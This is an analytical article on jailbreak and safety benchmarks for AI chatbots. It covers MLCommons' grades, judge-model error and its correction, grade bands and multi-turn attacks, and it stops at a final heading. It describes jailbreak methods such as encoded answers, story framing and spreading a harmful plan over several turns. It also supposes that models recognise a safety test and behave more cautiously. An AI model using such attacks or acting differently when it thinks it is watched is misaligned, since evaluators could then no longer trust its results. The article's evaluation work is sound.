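Safety may have many dimensions, and two tests can disagree because each measures a different one well, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. MLCommons could make the same argument about its twelve hazards.

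That is a better defense of the benchmark than of the single grade. If safety has many dimensions, a buyer has to know which ones the grade covers, and can't assume that a product with a good grade would do well on another organization's test.

### The charge of safetywashing

An earlier criticism was that developers could pass off general progress as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. About half of the safety benchmarks they checked correlated closely with that score. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was 81 percent. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety.

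This criticism doesn't fit jailbreak benchmarks well. Ren and colleagues tried three sets of jailbreaks and found that more capable models tended to resist somewhat less well, with correlations between capability and resistance of −28, −31 and −43 percent. A developer therefore could not have improved a jailbreak score through scale alone. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may be different today.

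They also found that more capable models scored much higher on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Two products with the same rate of violating answers may therefore differ greatly in how much a successful attacker would learn. A developer's grade could stay the same from one model to the next while each failure became more dangerous.

### Who trusts the grades

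Yu and colleagues warn that strong results "can foster a false sense of security", but they reviewed benchmarks and did not study the people who read the results. Two sets of interviews come closer to doing so.

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One feared that benchmarks, which she had often found lacking, could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. Another saw benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign" that let a company declare its product okay.

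The same interviews suggest that a passing grade is unlikely to mislead insiders. The participants did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own systems. Those in industry relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a product. One participant did not know whether anyone had adopted his published benchmark, and four of the five had never updated theirs.

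For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute signal. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved, and one engineer compared a very poor result to a "hammer blow". These practitioners were already using benchmarks as a minimum standard, without prompting from MLCommons or FAR.AI.

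One software developer told Hardy and colleagues that he had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A research scientist who built safety tests said he got "very nervous" when people called a model launchable based on one. Some people evidently do say this, but the interviews don't show how many.

Both studies are weak evidence against the claim that readers trust grades too much, because the samples are small and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. Hardy and colleagues asked about AI benchmarks in general, and Li and colleagues interviewed people who worked on topics such as mental health and bias, not jailbreaks.

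More importantly, nearly all the participants worked with AI professionally, but MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, said in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that he wanted grades "a nonexpert can actually understand". The small dashboard survey by Emmerson and colleagues offers a hint of how nonexperts might read such grades. Far more people in it said they understood what the scores meant than said they understood what the scores left out.

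MLCommons has sent such readers mixed messages. In its launch announcement for AILuminate v1.0, carried by insideHPC, it offered a risk analysis that companies could "immediately" use in their decisions. For its draft jailbreak benchmark, it warns that the judge's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", but lists auditors and policymakers among the intended users. These statements don't contradict each other, because they concern different tests. But a purchasing officer who sees only "Very Good" on a vendor's website won't see either statement.

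Warnings may not help much even when they are easy to find. One part of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, mainly tests whether a model can answer a question when the text supplies the answer. BBQ's creators presented that part as a comparison for the rest, but Ren and colleagues found that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, reported it as a safety result. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score was often the only bias result in commercial model releases, although it ranked models more like a reasoning test than a bias test. The companies that published those scores employ experts who could have read the documentation, but their customers saw the scores without it.

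## Can the score itself be trusted?

Even a buyer who reads all of a benchmark's documentation must rely on an AI model to count the violating answers. If that model mislabels many answers, the score is wrong even for the benchmark's own prompts and is unlikely to predict attacks any better. The score can also mislead when every label is right, because a developer may have trained its system on the test.

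### How judge models err

A judge can pass an answer that violates the standard, or flag one that is acceptable. Jailbreaks make both mistakes more likely because they produce strange answers. Some are written in code or as part of a story. Others open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material, or sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports that trained human raters struggle with such answers too. It is the full release that followed the two drafts, and it grades eight open-weight models by name.

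For the first draft, version 0.5, Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges. They built the test set by applying every attack technique to 921 items with known labels. The table's last column applies the published error rates to a hypothetical chatbot that gives violating answers 20 percent of the time.

| Candidate judge | Violating answers it passed | Acceptable answers it flagged | Score it would give the imaginary chatbot |
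|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

The same answers could score 4 percent or 78 percent, depending on the judge. Candidate 4 gives the score closest to the true one, but only because its errors nearly cancel. It misses more than a third of the violating answers and raises about as many false alarms. MLCommons preferred candidate 1 because it considers a missed violation worse than a false alarm.

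### Correcting the score

If you know how often a judge makes each mistake, you can work backward from its score to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-violating rate) ÷ (1 − false-non-violating rate − false-violating rate)

The false-violating rate is the share of acceptable answers that the judge flags, and the false-non-violating rate is the share of violating answers that it passes. In version 0.5, the judge labeled 39.9 percent of answers under attack as violating. The correction gives:

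(0.399 − 0.297) ÷ (1 − 0.171 − 0.297) ≈ 0.19

By this arithmetic, about 19 percent of the answers really were violating, half as many as reported. But for plain prompts, where the observed rate was 20.1 percent, the result is impossible:

(0.201 − 0.297) ÷ (1 − 0.171 − 0.297) ≈ −0.18

A judge that flags 29.7 percent of acceptable answers would give a score of 29.7 percent even to a system whose answers were all acceptable. Since the average score on plain prompts was only 20.1 percent, the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of acceptable answers there. This is plausible, because Goel and colleagues measured its error rates on items altered by attacks. In their smaller trial with images, a version of the same judge flagged only 9.0 percent of acceptable answers to unaltered prompts.

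Some of the Resilience Gap may therefore come from the judge. Under attack, the models gave more violating answers, the judge wrongly flagged more answers as violating, or both. How much each contributed depends on the judge's false-violating rate for plain prompts, which the published figures don't include. The next table uses several possible values for that rate, on the assumption that the judge missed 17.1 percent of violating answers both with and without attacks.

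| Assumed false-violating rate on plain prompts | Corrected rate, plain prompts | Corrected rate, under attack | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 19% | −5 points |
| 5% | 19% | 19% | 0 points |
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 5 points |
| 20% | 0% | 19% | 19 points |

The reported gap was 19.8 points. Depending on one unknown number, the attacks may have caused nearly all of it or none of it.

These corrected figures are rough too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. If the false-violating rate under attack were 25 percent instead of 29.7 percent, the corrected rate would be 26 percent instead of 19.

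The correction also carries over from one model to another only if the judge errs equally often on both, and the version 0.5 results show that it didn't. At least two models were still graded Good under attack, so the judge flagged less than 23.1 percent of their answers. If it had flagged 29.7 percent of every model's acceptable answers, no model could have had a flag rate that low.

### The version 1.0 judge

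MLCommons replaced the single judge with a group of models that works in stages. The group checks whether the answer is a refusal, decodes it if necessary, and then scores it from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the answer presents the harmful behavior as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, an answer that scores 2 on either scale is a violation, so condemning a crime doesn't excuse an answer that explains how to commit it.

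The new judge passed 16.4 percent of violating answers and flagged 37.9 percent of acceptable ones. The second rate is higher than the old judge's, but the two judges were tested on different sets, so this doesn't prove that the new one is worse. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that its error is well above their target.

Across the eight models, the judge labeled 11.08 percent of answers to plain prompts and 18.65 percent of answers under attack as violating. The correction now gives impossible results for both:

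| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating answers passed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Observed rate, plain prompts | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Corrected rate, plain prompts | −18% | −59% |
| Observed rate, under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Corrected rate, under attack | 19% | −42% |

In the benchmark, the judge must have flagged acceptable answers less than half as often as it did in its own evaluation. One possible reason is that the evaluation's answers were unusually hard to label. MLCommons used 859 answers to just 15 seed prompts, altered by ten attacks. If the benchmark produced more flat refusals, which are easy to label, the judge would have made fewer mistakes there.

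That would make the scores more trustworthy, but their error rate would still be unknown. If the judge raised no false alarms and missed 16.4 percent of violations, the true violation rate under attack was about 22 percent. If all its flags were false alarms, the true rate could have been close to zero.

Pinterest avoids this problem when it uses an AI judge to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates on random subsamples of the same content the judge measures. MLCommons could have people label a random sample of each model's answers, with and without attacks. The error rates used to correct each score would then come from the same set of answers as the score.

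The human labels also need improvement. Nine reviewers labeled the same 40 answers. Their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. A single reviewer labeled the other 819 answers. MLCommons plans a larger set for version 1.1 and a more thorough process for settling disagreements.

Even with a perfect judge, the version 1.0 rate for plain prompts would be a poor estimate of how often these models fail, because MLCommons chose the prompts partly by their results. It ran its practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew at least two answers judged violating. It then ranked these by how many models had answered safely, kept the top 75 for each hazard and had two reviewers pick 24. This is a sensible way to find requests that most models refuse and a jailbreak might unlock, but it tends to make the plain rate low because the ranking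 favors prompts on which exactly two of the 12 models failed.

### A perfect system could miss the top grade

If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable answers, even a chatbot that never gives a violating answer will miss the Excellent grade. The judge will flag about 120 of the chatbot's answers to the official prompts, ten times as many as the grade allows.

A perfect chatbot could earn the grade only if the judge flagged no more than about one acceptable answer in 1,000. Even at that error rate, the score would be hard to interpret. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1 percent of items truly violate a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

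According to their published error rates, the two jailbreak judges wrongly flag safe answers as violations about 300 and 380 times too often for this purpose. A perfect system would have been graded Fair if the version 0.5 judge had flagged 29.7 percent of its answers under attack.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar problem with the original safety benchmark, which uses a different judge. They consider judge error the largest source of error they have seen, and they say a system's possible scores can span several grades. MLCommons also warns, on a results page for the French version, of "considerable variance" between test outcomes and actual behavior, partly because of noise in the automatic evaluation.

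### Whether the noise cancels out

MLCommons replies that a noisy judge can still produce useful grades, because the same judge labels the reference system's answers. Goel and colleagues argue that their judge's signal is stable enough for this comparison to offset the noise. Ghosh and colleagues make the same argument for the original benchmark.

In a hypothetical example, a judge passes 17.1 percent of every system's violating answers and flags 10 percent of the acceptable ones. The missed violations lower two systems' measured violation rates by the same proportion, so the ratio between the rates doesn't change. But the false alarms add a similar amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio toward 1.

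| | True rate | Grade it deserves | Observed rate | Observed ratio to the reference | Grade it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 5% | Good | 13.6% | 1.00 | Good |
| Chatbot A | 2% | Very Good | 11.5% | 0.84 | Good |
| Chatbot B | 10% | Fair | 17.3% | 1.27 | Good |

Chatbot B gives five times as many violating answers as chatbot A, but both get the same grade. Their observed rates are still in the right order, so a buyer who can see them should compare the chatbots by those rates.

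Even the ranking of systems can be wrong if the judge errs more often on some than on others. A model that responds to attacks with long stories may trigger more false alarms than one that refuses in a sentence. Maple and colleagues concede in the version 1.0 paper that judge error may vary between attacks, hazards and systems, and so may not cancel out evenly.

MLCommons took a stricter view in February 2026, when Maple and colleagues wrote in the version 0.7 paper that limitations in their evaluation kept the results from supporting "strong or stable claims about system robustness". Without separate error rates for each family of attacks, a good average could have hidden the judge's high error rate on one of them. The team withheld the results because publishing them could have misled readers. One of its conditions for the next release was that MLCommons would assess the judge separately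 for each family.

Version 1.0 reports only overall error rates for its judge. MLCommons dropped one of the twelve attacks from the analysis after finding that the judge could not handle it properly. It also withheld each model's results for individual hazards, because it could not give margins of error that included the judge's mistakes. The overall grades have the same weakness, but MLCommons published them because it considered the judge stable enough for relative grading.

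Large differences between models in version 1.0 are more likely to be real than small ones. The three smaller models had an average Resilience Gap of about 21 points, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had one of 3.3. A modest change in the false-alarm rate could produce a gap that small, so ranking GPT-OSS above or below a model with a gap of zero would be a mistake.

### Training to the test

A developer who has the test prompts can train a system to refuse them without making it much safer. MLCommons keeps its official safety prompts private and holds others in reserve, which it can rotate in to check for this kind of training. Ghosh and colleagues say that developers who tune their systems to the test can be excluded, but enforcement relies partly on the developers' own declarations.

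Private prompts are also hard to keep secret, because MLCommons has to send them to a service that the developer or a partner controls when it tests a closed model. Ghosh and colleagues list this as one way a benchmark can fail. It is one reason version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark covers only open-weight models, which MLCommons can test while controlling what happens to the data.

The jailbreak benchmark has weaker protection against training to the test. Anyone can download the seed prompts used in version 0.5. Version 1.0 also takes its 264 seeds from the practice set, although MLCommons keeps the attack versions secret. MLCommons plans to use official prompts in version 1.1.

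Training a system on the seed prompts could improve its plain grade but widen its Resilience Gap. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse these prompts, and its rate of violating answers to the plain versions falls from 20 to 5 percent. If the attacks still succeed 30 percent of the time, the gap grows from 10 to 25 points. A buyer would conclude that the chatbot had become more fragile, although its resistance to attack hadn't changed. Neither jailbreak paper presents evidence that a developer has done this.

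A test can also be biased against a model used to create it. MLCommons used one of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to write prompts for one attack and to choose the settings for others. Maple and colleagues noticed only after running the test that Qwen had been used to write prompts. They warn that this may have inflated the model's gap, but they calculate that removing the attack that used those prompts would not change its grade.

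### Recognizing the attack or the test

Three models in version 1.0 gave fewer violating answers under attack than on plain prompts: Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet tell which is right. The models may have recognized the attacks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts. Or the judge may have failed to understand the answers.

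Each explanation implies a different risk for a buyer. If the model recognized familiar attacks, it is protected against people who copy them, but perhaps not against someone who invents a new one. If the model merely misinterpreted the attacks, it could become vulnerable when its developer makes it more capable. If the judge misinterpreted the model's answers, it may have missed harmful ones.

Testers could learn more about why a model refuses by applying the same attacks to harmless requests. A model that refuses a disguised request for a cake recipe is reacting to the disguise. MLCommons says it may test separately for refusals triggered by the attack and refusals triggered by the hazard.

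A model could also recognize that it is taking a safety test and answer more cautiously than it would for a user. A better judge would not fix this, because the score would be too good even if every label were correct. AILuminate's prompts might make the test easier to recognize, since MLCommons designed them to be clear-cut and states that they "are not real prompts". One check would be to compare a model's benchmark answers with its answers to similar requests from people who don't know they are part of a test. Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use such conversations in the benchmark, because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests.

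## Do grades still separate the best systems?

Even an accurate score is little help in choosing between leading products if they all get the same grade. The named AILuminate results are the obvious place to check, although they are two years old.

### The grades of 2024

MLCommons lists 15 systems on its results page for AILuminate v1.0, all of them from 2024:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
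| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with output moderation, Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

Twelve of the 15 systems have one of two grades, and more than half have a Good. Two of these systems picked at random would have the same grade a third of the time.

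The most capable systems did not cluster in the top grades. The flagship models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B got the same grade as Phi 3.5 Mini, which can run on a laptop. Google's small open model, Gemma 2 9B, got one grade higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The grades depended more on the developer than on the size of the model. Anthropic's two models had the same grade, and so did OpenAI's two and Meta's two. Mistral's larger and smaller models both got a Fair through the ordinary API, and both rose one grade, to Good, with output moderation switched on.

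A one-grade lead may not carry over to another language. In the French version of the test, MLCommons gave Mistral Large with moderation a Very Good and Gemma 2 9B a Good, the reverse of their English grades. The French page has grades for only three systems and lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. If providers with weak products are more likely to do this, the published grades will make the market look safer than it is.

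These results can't show whether today's leading systems cluster in the top grades, because none of the 15 systems is a current flagship. Other fixed tests suggest that such clustering is now common.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford AIMS's database of AI test results marks at least three safety tests as saturated. Its *SimpleSafetyTests* page covers 81 models and 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. Its *Anthropic Red Team* page also covers 81 models, with 995 prompts that people wrote while trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Its *AIR-Bench 2024* page covers the largest of the three tests, which has 7,723 items based on government regulations and company policies.

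Testing firms have run into the same problem. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the content-moderation test WildGuardTest from an index of models that make decisions, citing the test's "high saturation".

Models can differ in safety even when a short test is saturated. If a model answers all 100 SimpleSafetyTests requests safely, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 3.6 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). Another model with the same perfect score might fail 30 times less often. AIR-Bench has 77 times as many items, so size is a less likely explanation for its saturation. Adding prompts does little to separate models if nearly all of them refuse every prompt.

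### Why strong systems share a band

AILuminate has more than enough prompts to separate most products, but its grades discard much of that information. Very Good begins at half the reference system's violation rate and extends down to 0.1 percent, where Excellent begins. The ratio between the two ends of the band is therefore:

(0.5 × reference rate) ÷ 0.1 percent

In MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark, the reference rate was about 15.4 percent, so the worst rate in the grade band that is widest in relative terms is 77 times the best. The safest products are most likely to fall in this band. A product that gives violating answers to 0.2 percent of prompts would get the same grade as one that does so for 7 percent. The ratio is only three for Good and two for Fair.

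This happens because MLCommons ties the scale to open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A product earns a Very Good once its violation rate is half the reference rate, and further improvement doesn't change the grade until the rate falls below 0.1 percent. If small open models improved until the reference rate was 2 percent, the ratio between the highest and lowest violation rates in the Very Good band would shrink to 10. At a reference rate of 0.2 percent, the band would disappear.

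The choice of reference model also mattered in 2024. Gemma 2 9B was the only small open model graded Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half that of the second-best small open model, which MLCommons used as the reference. If MLCommons had used Gemma instead, every grade boundary except the one for Excellent would have been at least twice as strict, and the actual reference model would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

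### What 12,000 prompts can show

A product with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent should give about 12 violating answers to AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts. On 1,200 prompts, the number in the draft jailbreak benchmark's seed set, it should give about one. Luck matters much more in the smaller test:

| | 12,000 prompts | 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violating answers observed | 12 | 1 |
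| 95% confidence interval for the true rate | 0.05% to 0.17% | 0.002% to 0.46% |
| Violating answers a rival must give before the difference is statistically significant | 25 (0.21%) | 8 (0.67%) |
| Chance that a product with a true rate of 0.2% meets the standard for Excellent | 0.25% | 31% |

With 12,000 prompts, testers can tell two very safe products apart if one fails about twice as often as the other, but with 1,200 prompts it has to fail about eight times as often. Even a product with no failures on 1,200 prompts might not deserve an Excellent grade, because its true failure rate could be as high as 0.31 percent.

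The full test also gives uncertain results for systems near the cutoff for an Excellent grade. An Excellent, as the results page words it, requires a rate below 0.1 percent, which means at most 11 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. A product with a true rate of exactly 0.1 percent would have a 46 percent chance of meeting that standard. Testers would need to see five or fewer violating answers to be confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent.

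Sampling error is a smaller problem at higher violation rates. On a test of 12,000 prompts, a product that gives violating answers to 5.6 percent is measurably worse than one at 5 percent. A test of this size could distinguish about 20 levels between 0.1 and 7.7 percent, but all of them would receive the same grade, Very Good.

The grades for each hazard are less precise because each depends on only 1,000 prompts. An Excellent grade for indiscriminate weapons would allow no violating answers, so one chance violation could decide the grade.

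All these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the prompts as independent and every label as correct. MLCommons warns that a system may also answer the same prompt differently each time.

### An index that rewards helpful answers

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index with 56 models. The index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons capable of mass harm. It omits topics such as bias and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer.

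One of its five evaluations, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. Another, FORTRESS, tests safeguards against misuse that threatens national security or public safety. Scale Labs presents it as a response to general benchmarks that cover these dangers too thinly.

For each type of harm, the testers send both harmful and harmless requests. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would lose points, unlike on AILuminate.

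Including harmless requests in the score also helps separate the leading models, though not necessarily by how well they resist misuse. Suppose refusals count for two-thirds of the score. This weight and the three models below are hypothetical.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 97.7 |
| B | 99% | 70% | 89.3 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |

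A and B are equally good at refusing harmful requests, but their scores differ by more than eight points. That difference matters to a hospital that wants a helpful chatbot. Refusal rates, especially on the adversarial test, are a better guide to how the two models would fare against attackers.

Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open models locally with no safety classifiers. The local setup is a fair test of what an attacker could do, since an attacker is unlikely to add a filter. But a bank that deploys an open model can add one, and the Mistral results show how much difference that can make.

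The firm launched the index alongside a list of AI risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organizations. In October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) had presented a related white paper by the two companies, both of which release AI models. Industry partners helped to identify the harms that the index covers first. The list's supporters include Cisco, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, which sell security products, and Scale, which created FORTRESS. Some of these companies benefit when buyers worry about AI security, and others benefit when their own models do well, though this doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

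### Harder attacks and wider gaps

The clearest differences between current models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The company has tested 54 models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, and 54 against jailbreaks that seek help with biological ones. Some attacks use a single message and others a conversation. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. It published results for these three models in November 2026:

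| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries against Neon to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 50 against Astra. A patient amateur could make that many attempts against either model, but the difference could matter if the provider bans users after repeated attempts.

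Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. By the usual formula for statistical significance, the chemical results for Astra and Neon differ significantly if Gray Swan made at least about 140 independent attempts on each. Separating Astra from Sol would take about 1,700 attempts on each for the chemical results and more than 14,000 for the biological results, which are closer.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In the latest, from November 16 to 27, participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent of them succeeded. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4 percent. Each model faced more than 200,000 attempts on average, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

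Gray Swan has commercial interests too, because it sells AI security products and gains when buyers see that models can fail. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the best results quoted here. The company publishes an independence policy, and outsiders supply the attacks in its competitions, which makes it harder to favor one developer.

Other tests also find wide differences. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models with a platform that turns written safety policies into adversarial prompts. Their average safety scores ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 percent. The models did well in established areas such as misinformation, which suggests that developers improve most on risks that are already widely tested. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the platform. Whitehead (2026),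 in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that Gray Swan also found large differences in how models behave as agents.

### Real safety, easy prompts or coarse bands

Leading models could share a grade because they are all hard to misuse, because the prompts are too easy or because the grade bands are too wide. If the models were all about equally hard to misuse, they would also score similarly under harder attacks. If the prompts were too easy, the models' raw scores would be close together on the existing test but spread out on a harder one. If the grade bands were too wide, the raw scores would already differ on the existing test.

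Some of the crowding reflects real progress in safety, since models that refuse nearly every blunt request for help with violence are better than models that don't. But the Gray Swan results suggest that leading models are not equally secure, so easy prompts are the more likely reason raw scores bunch together on the older tests.

Even if MLCommons made its prompts harder, its wide grade bands would hide many of the remaining differences between systems. Under the boundaries of its draft jailbreak benchmark, success rates of 1.4 and 5.7 percent would both earn a Very Good. In Gray Swan's November competition, attacks on the easiest model to jailbreak succeeded 38 times as often as attacks on the hardest, yet the two models would be only one grade apart. These tests differ from AILuminate, so the comparison shows only how much detail such bands can hide.

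MLCommons could fix the problem of wide grade bands simply by publishing each system's violation rate and confidence interval beside its grade. The problem of easy prompts is harder to fix, because a test hard enough to separate the best systems today may be too easy to do so within a year or two. Stronger attacks don't always separate them either. In FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models, no attack succeeded against two of them, so the test could not rank those two against each other by the cost of a successful attack.

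Defenders of grades can reply that a minimum standard doesn't have to rank the best products. MLCommons states on its French results page that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning only a bad result is informative. A test that nearly every leading product passes can still catch the exception, such as a new release whose filter has stopped working. In 2024, OLMo 7B did much worse than the rest on AILuminate, and the results showed Mistral's customers that they should turn on moderation.

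This reply justifies a pass mark at Good, but not using higher grades to choose between products. Yet MLCommons also states that higher grades indicate "significantly" higher levels of safety. That may be true of a Very Good compared with a Good on the same set of prompts. But if two products both have a Very Good, the grade gives a buyer no reason to prefer either, even if one fails many times as often as the other.

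## Does a single-prompt test predict behaviour in a conversation?

AILuminate grades a chatbot's answer to a single message. Real users can keep talking, so a product might do well on the test and still give a harmful answer a few messages into a conversation.

A conversation helps an attacker, who can see what the system refused and try something else. Earlier messages can also make a later request look harmless. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,364 Italian conversations for studying attacks in which hostile intent emerges gradually.

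An attacker can also spread the harm over several answers. Suppose a chatbot explains one part of a fraud in each of four answers, and each part could pass as ordinary business advice. A judge that grades one answer at a time would mark all four as safe, although together they form a plan for the fraud.

According to *M2S* (2025), Scale AI found in 2024 that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, while automated single-prompt attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

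### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In May 2026, Cisco published a study of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It tested each model on 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, grouped into 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The single prompts were adversarial too, so the single-prompt part of the study is more like MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark than MLCommons' plain safety test.

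| Model | Successful single prompts (%) | Successful multi-turn attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 3.6 | 16.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 to 3.64 | 13.53 |
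| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.19 to 3.64 | 13.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6 | 12.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6 | 12.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6 | 12.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

Most of these rates come from Cisco's report. The single-prompt rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). Those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two small GPT models follow from leaderboard scores that Shvartsman quotes in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the table shows Cisco's range for the whole Claude family.

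Twelve of the 15 models did worse in conversation, and Amazon's three Nova models did better. For eight models the two rates differed by more than 15 points. Cisco recommends that companies review any model with a gap that large before deploying it. This rule would miss Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold but by only nine points.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by about half, from 88.30 to 43.47 percent. A buyer who saw a grade for this model would need to know whether the testers had turned reasoning on.

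### Order and level

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is about 0.5 (0.48 to 0.51, depending on the exact rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). If you picked two of these models at random, the one with the lower single-prompt rate would also hold up better in conversation about two times in three, whereas a guess would be right half the time.

That estimate is rough because it comes from only 15 models. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.8. The estimate is also strongly influenced by one model, Nova 2 Lite, which had the fourth-highest single-prompt rate and the lowest multi-turn rate. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.7.

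Some of the disagreement is noise. Cisco ran about 466 attacks on each model, so a multi-turn success rate of 13 percent has a margin of error of about three points. Most of the seven models between 11 and 16 percent are too close to rank. But noise can't explain why multi-turn attacks succeeded twice as often against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as against GPT-5.4 Mini, even though GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts better.

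Single-prompt tests were much worse at predicting the level of risk. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite had almost the same single-prompt rate, about 34 percent, but their multi-turn rates were 88 and 8 percent. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold in conversation, while Nova 2 Lite's fell by three-quarters, so no fixed multiplier could convert single-prompt rates into multi-turn rates.

A benchmark that includes conversations can still obscure a model's weakness in them if its grade averages them with single prompts. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that the combined score on Cisco's own leaderboard gives equal weight to resistance to single prompts and to multi-turn attacks, and that 85 or more counts as Excellent. By this formula GPT-5.4 scores 86.3 and rates as Excellent, even though almost a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Its multi-turn score alone, 75.3,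 would rate as Good.

### What Cisco's gap measures

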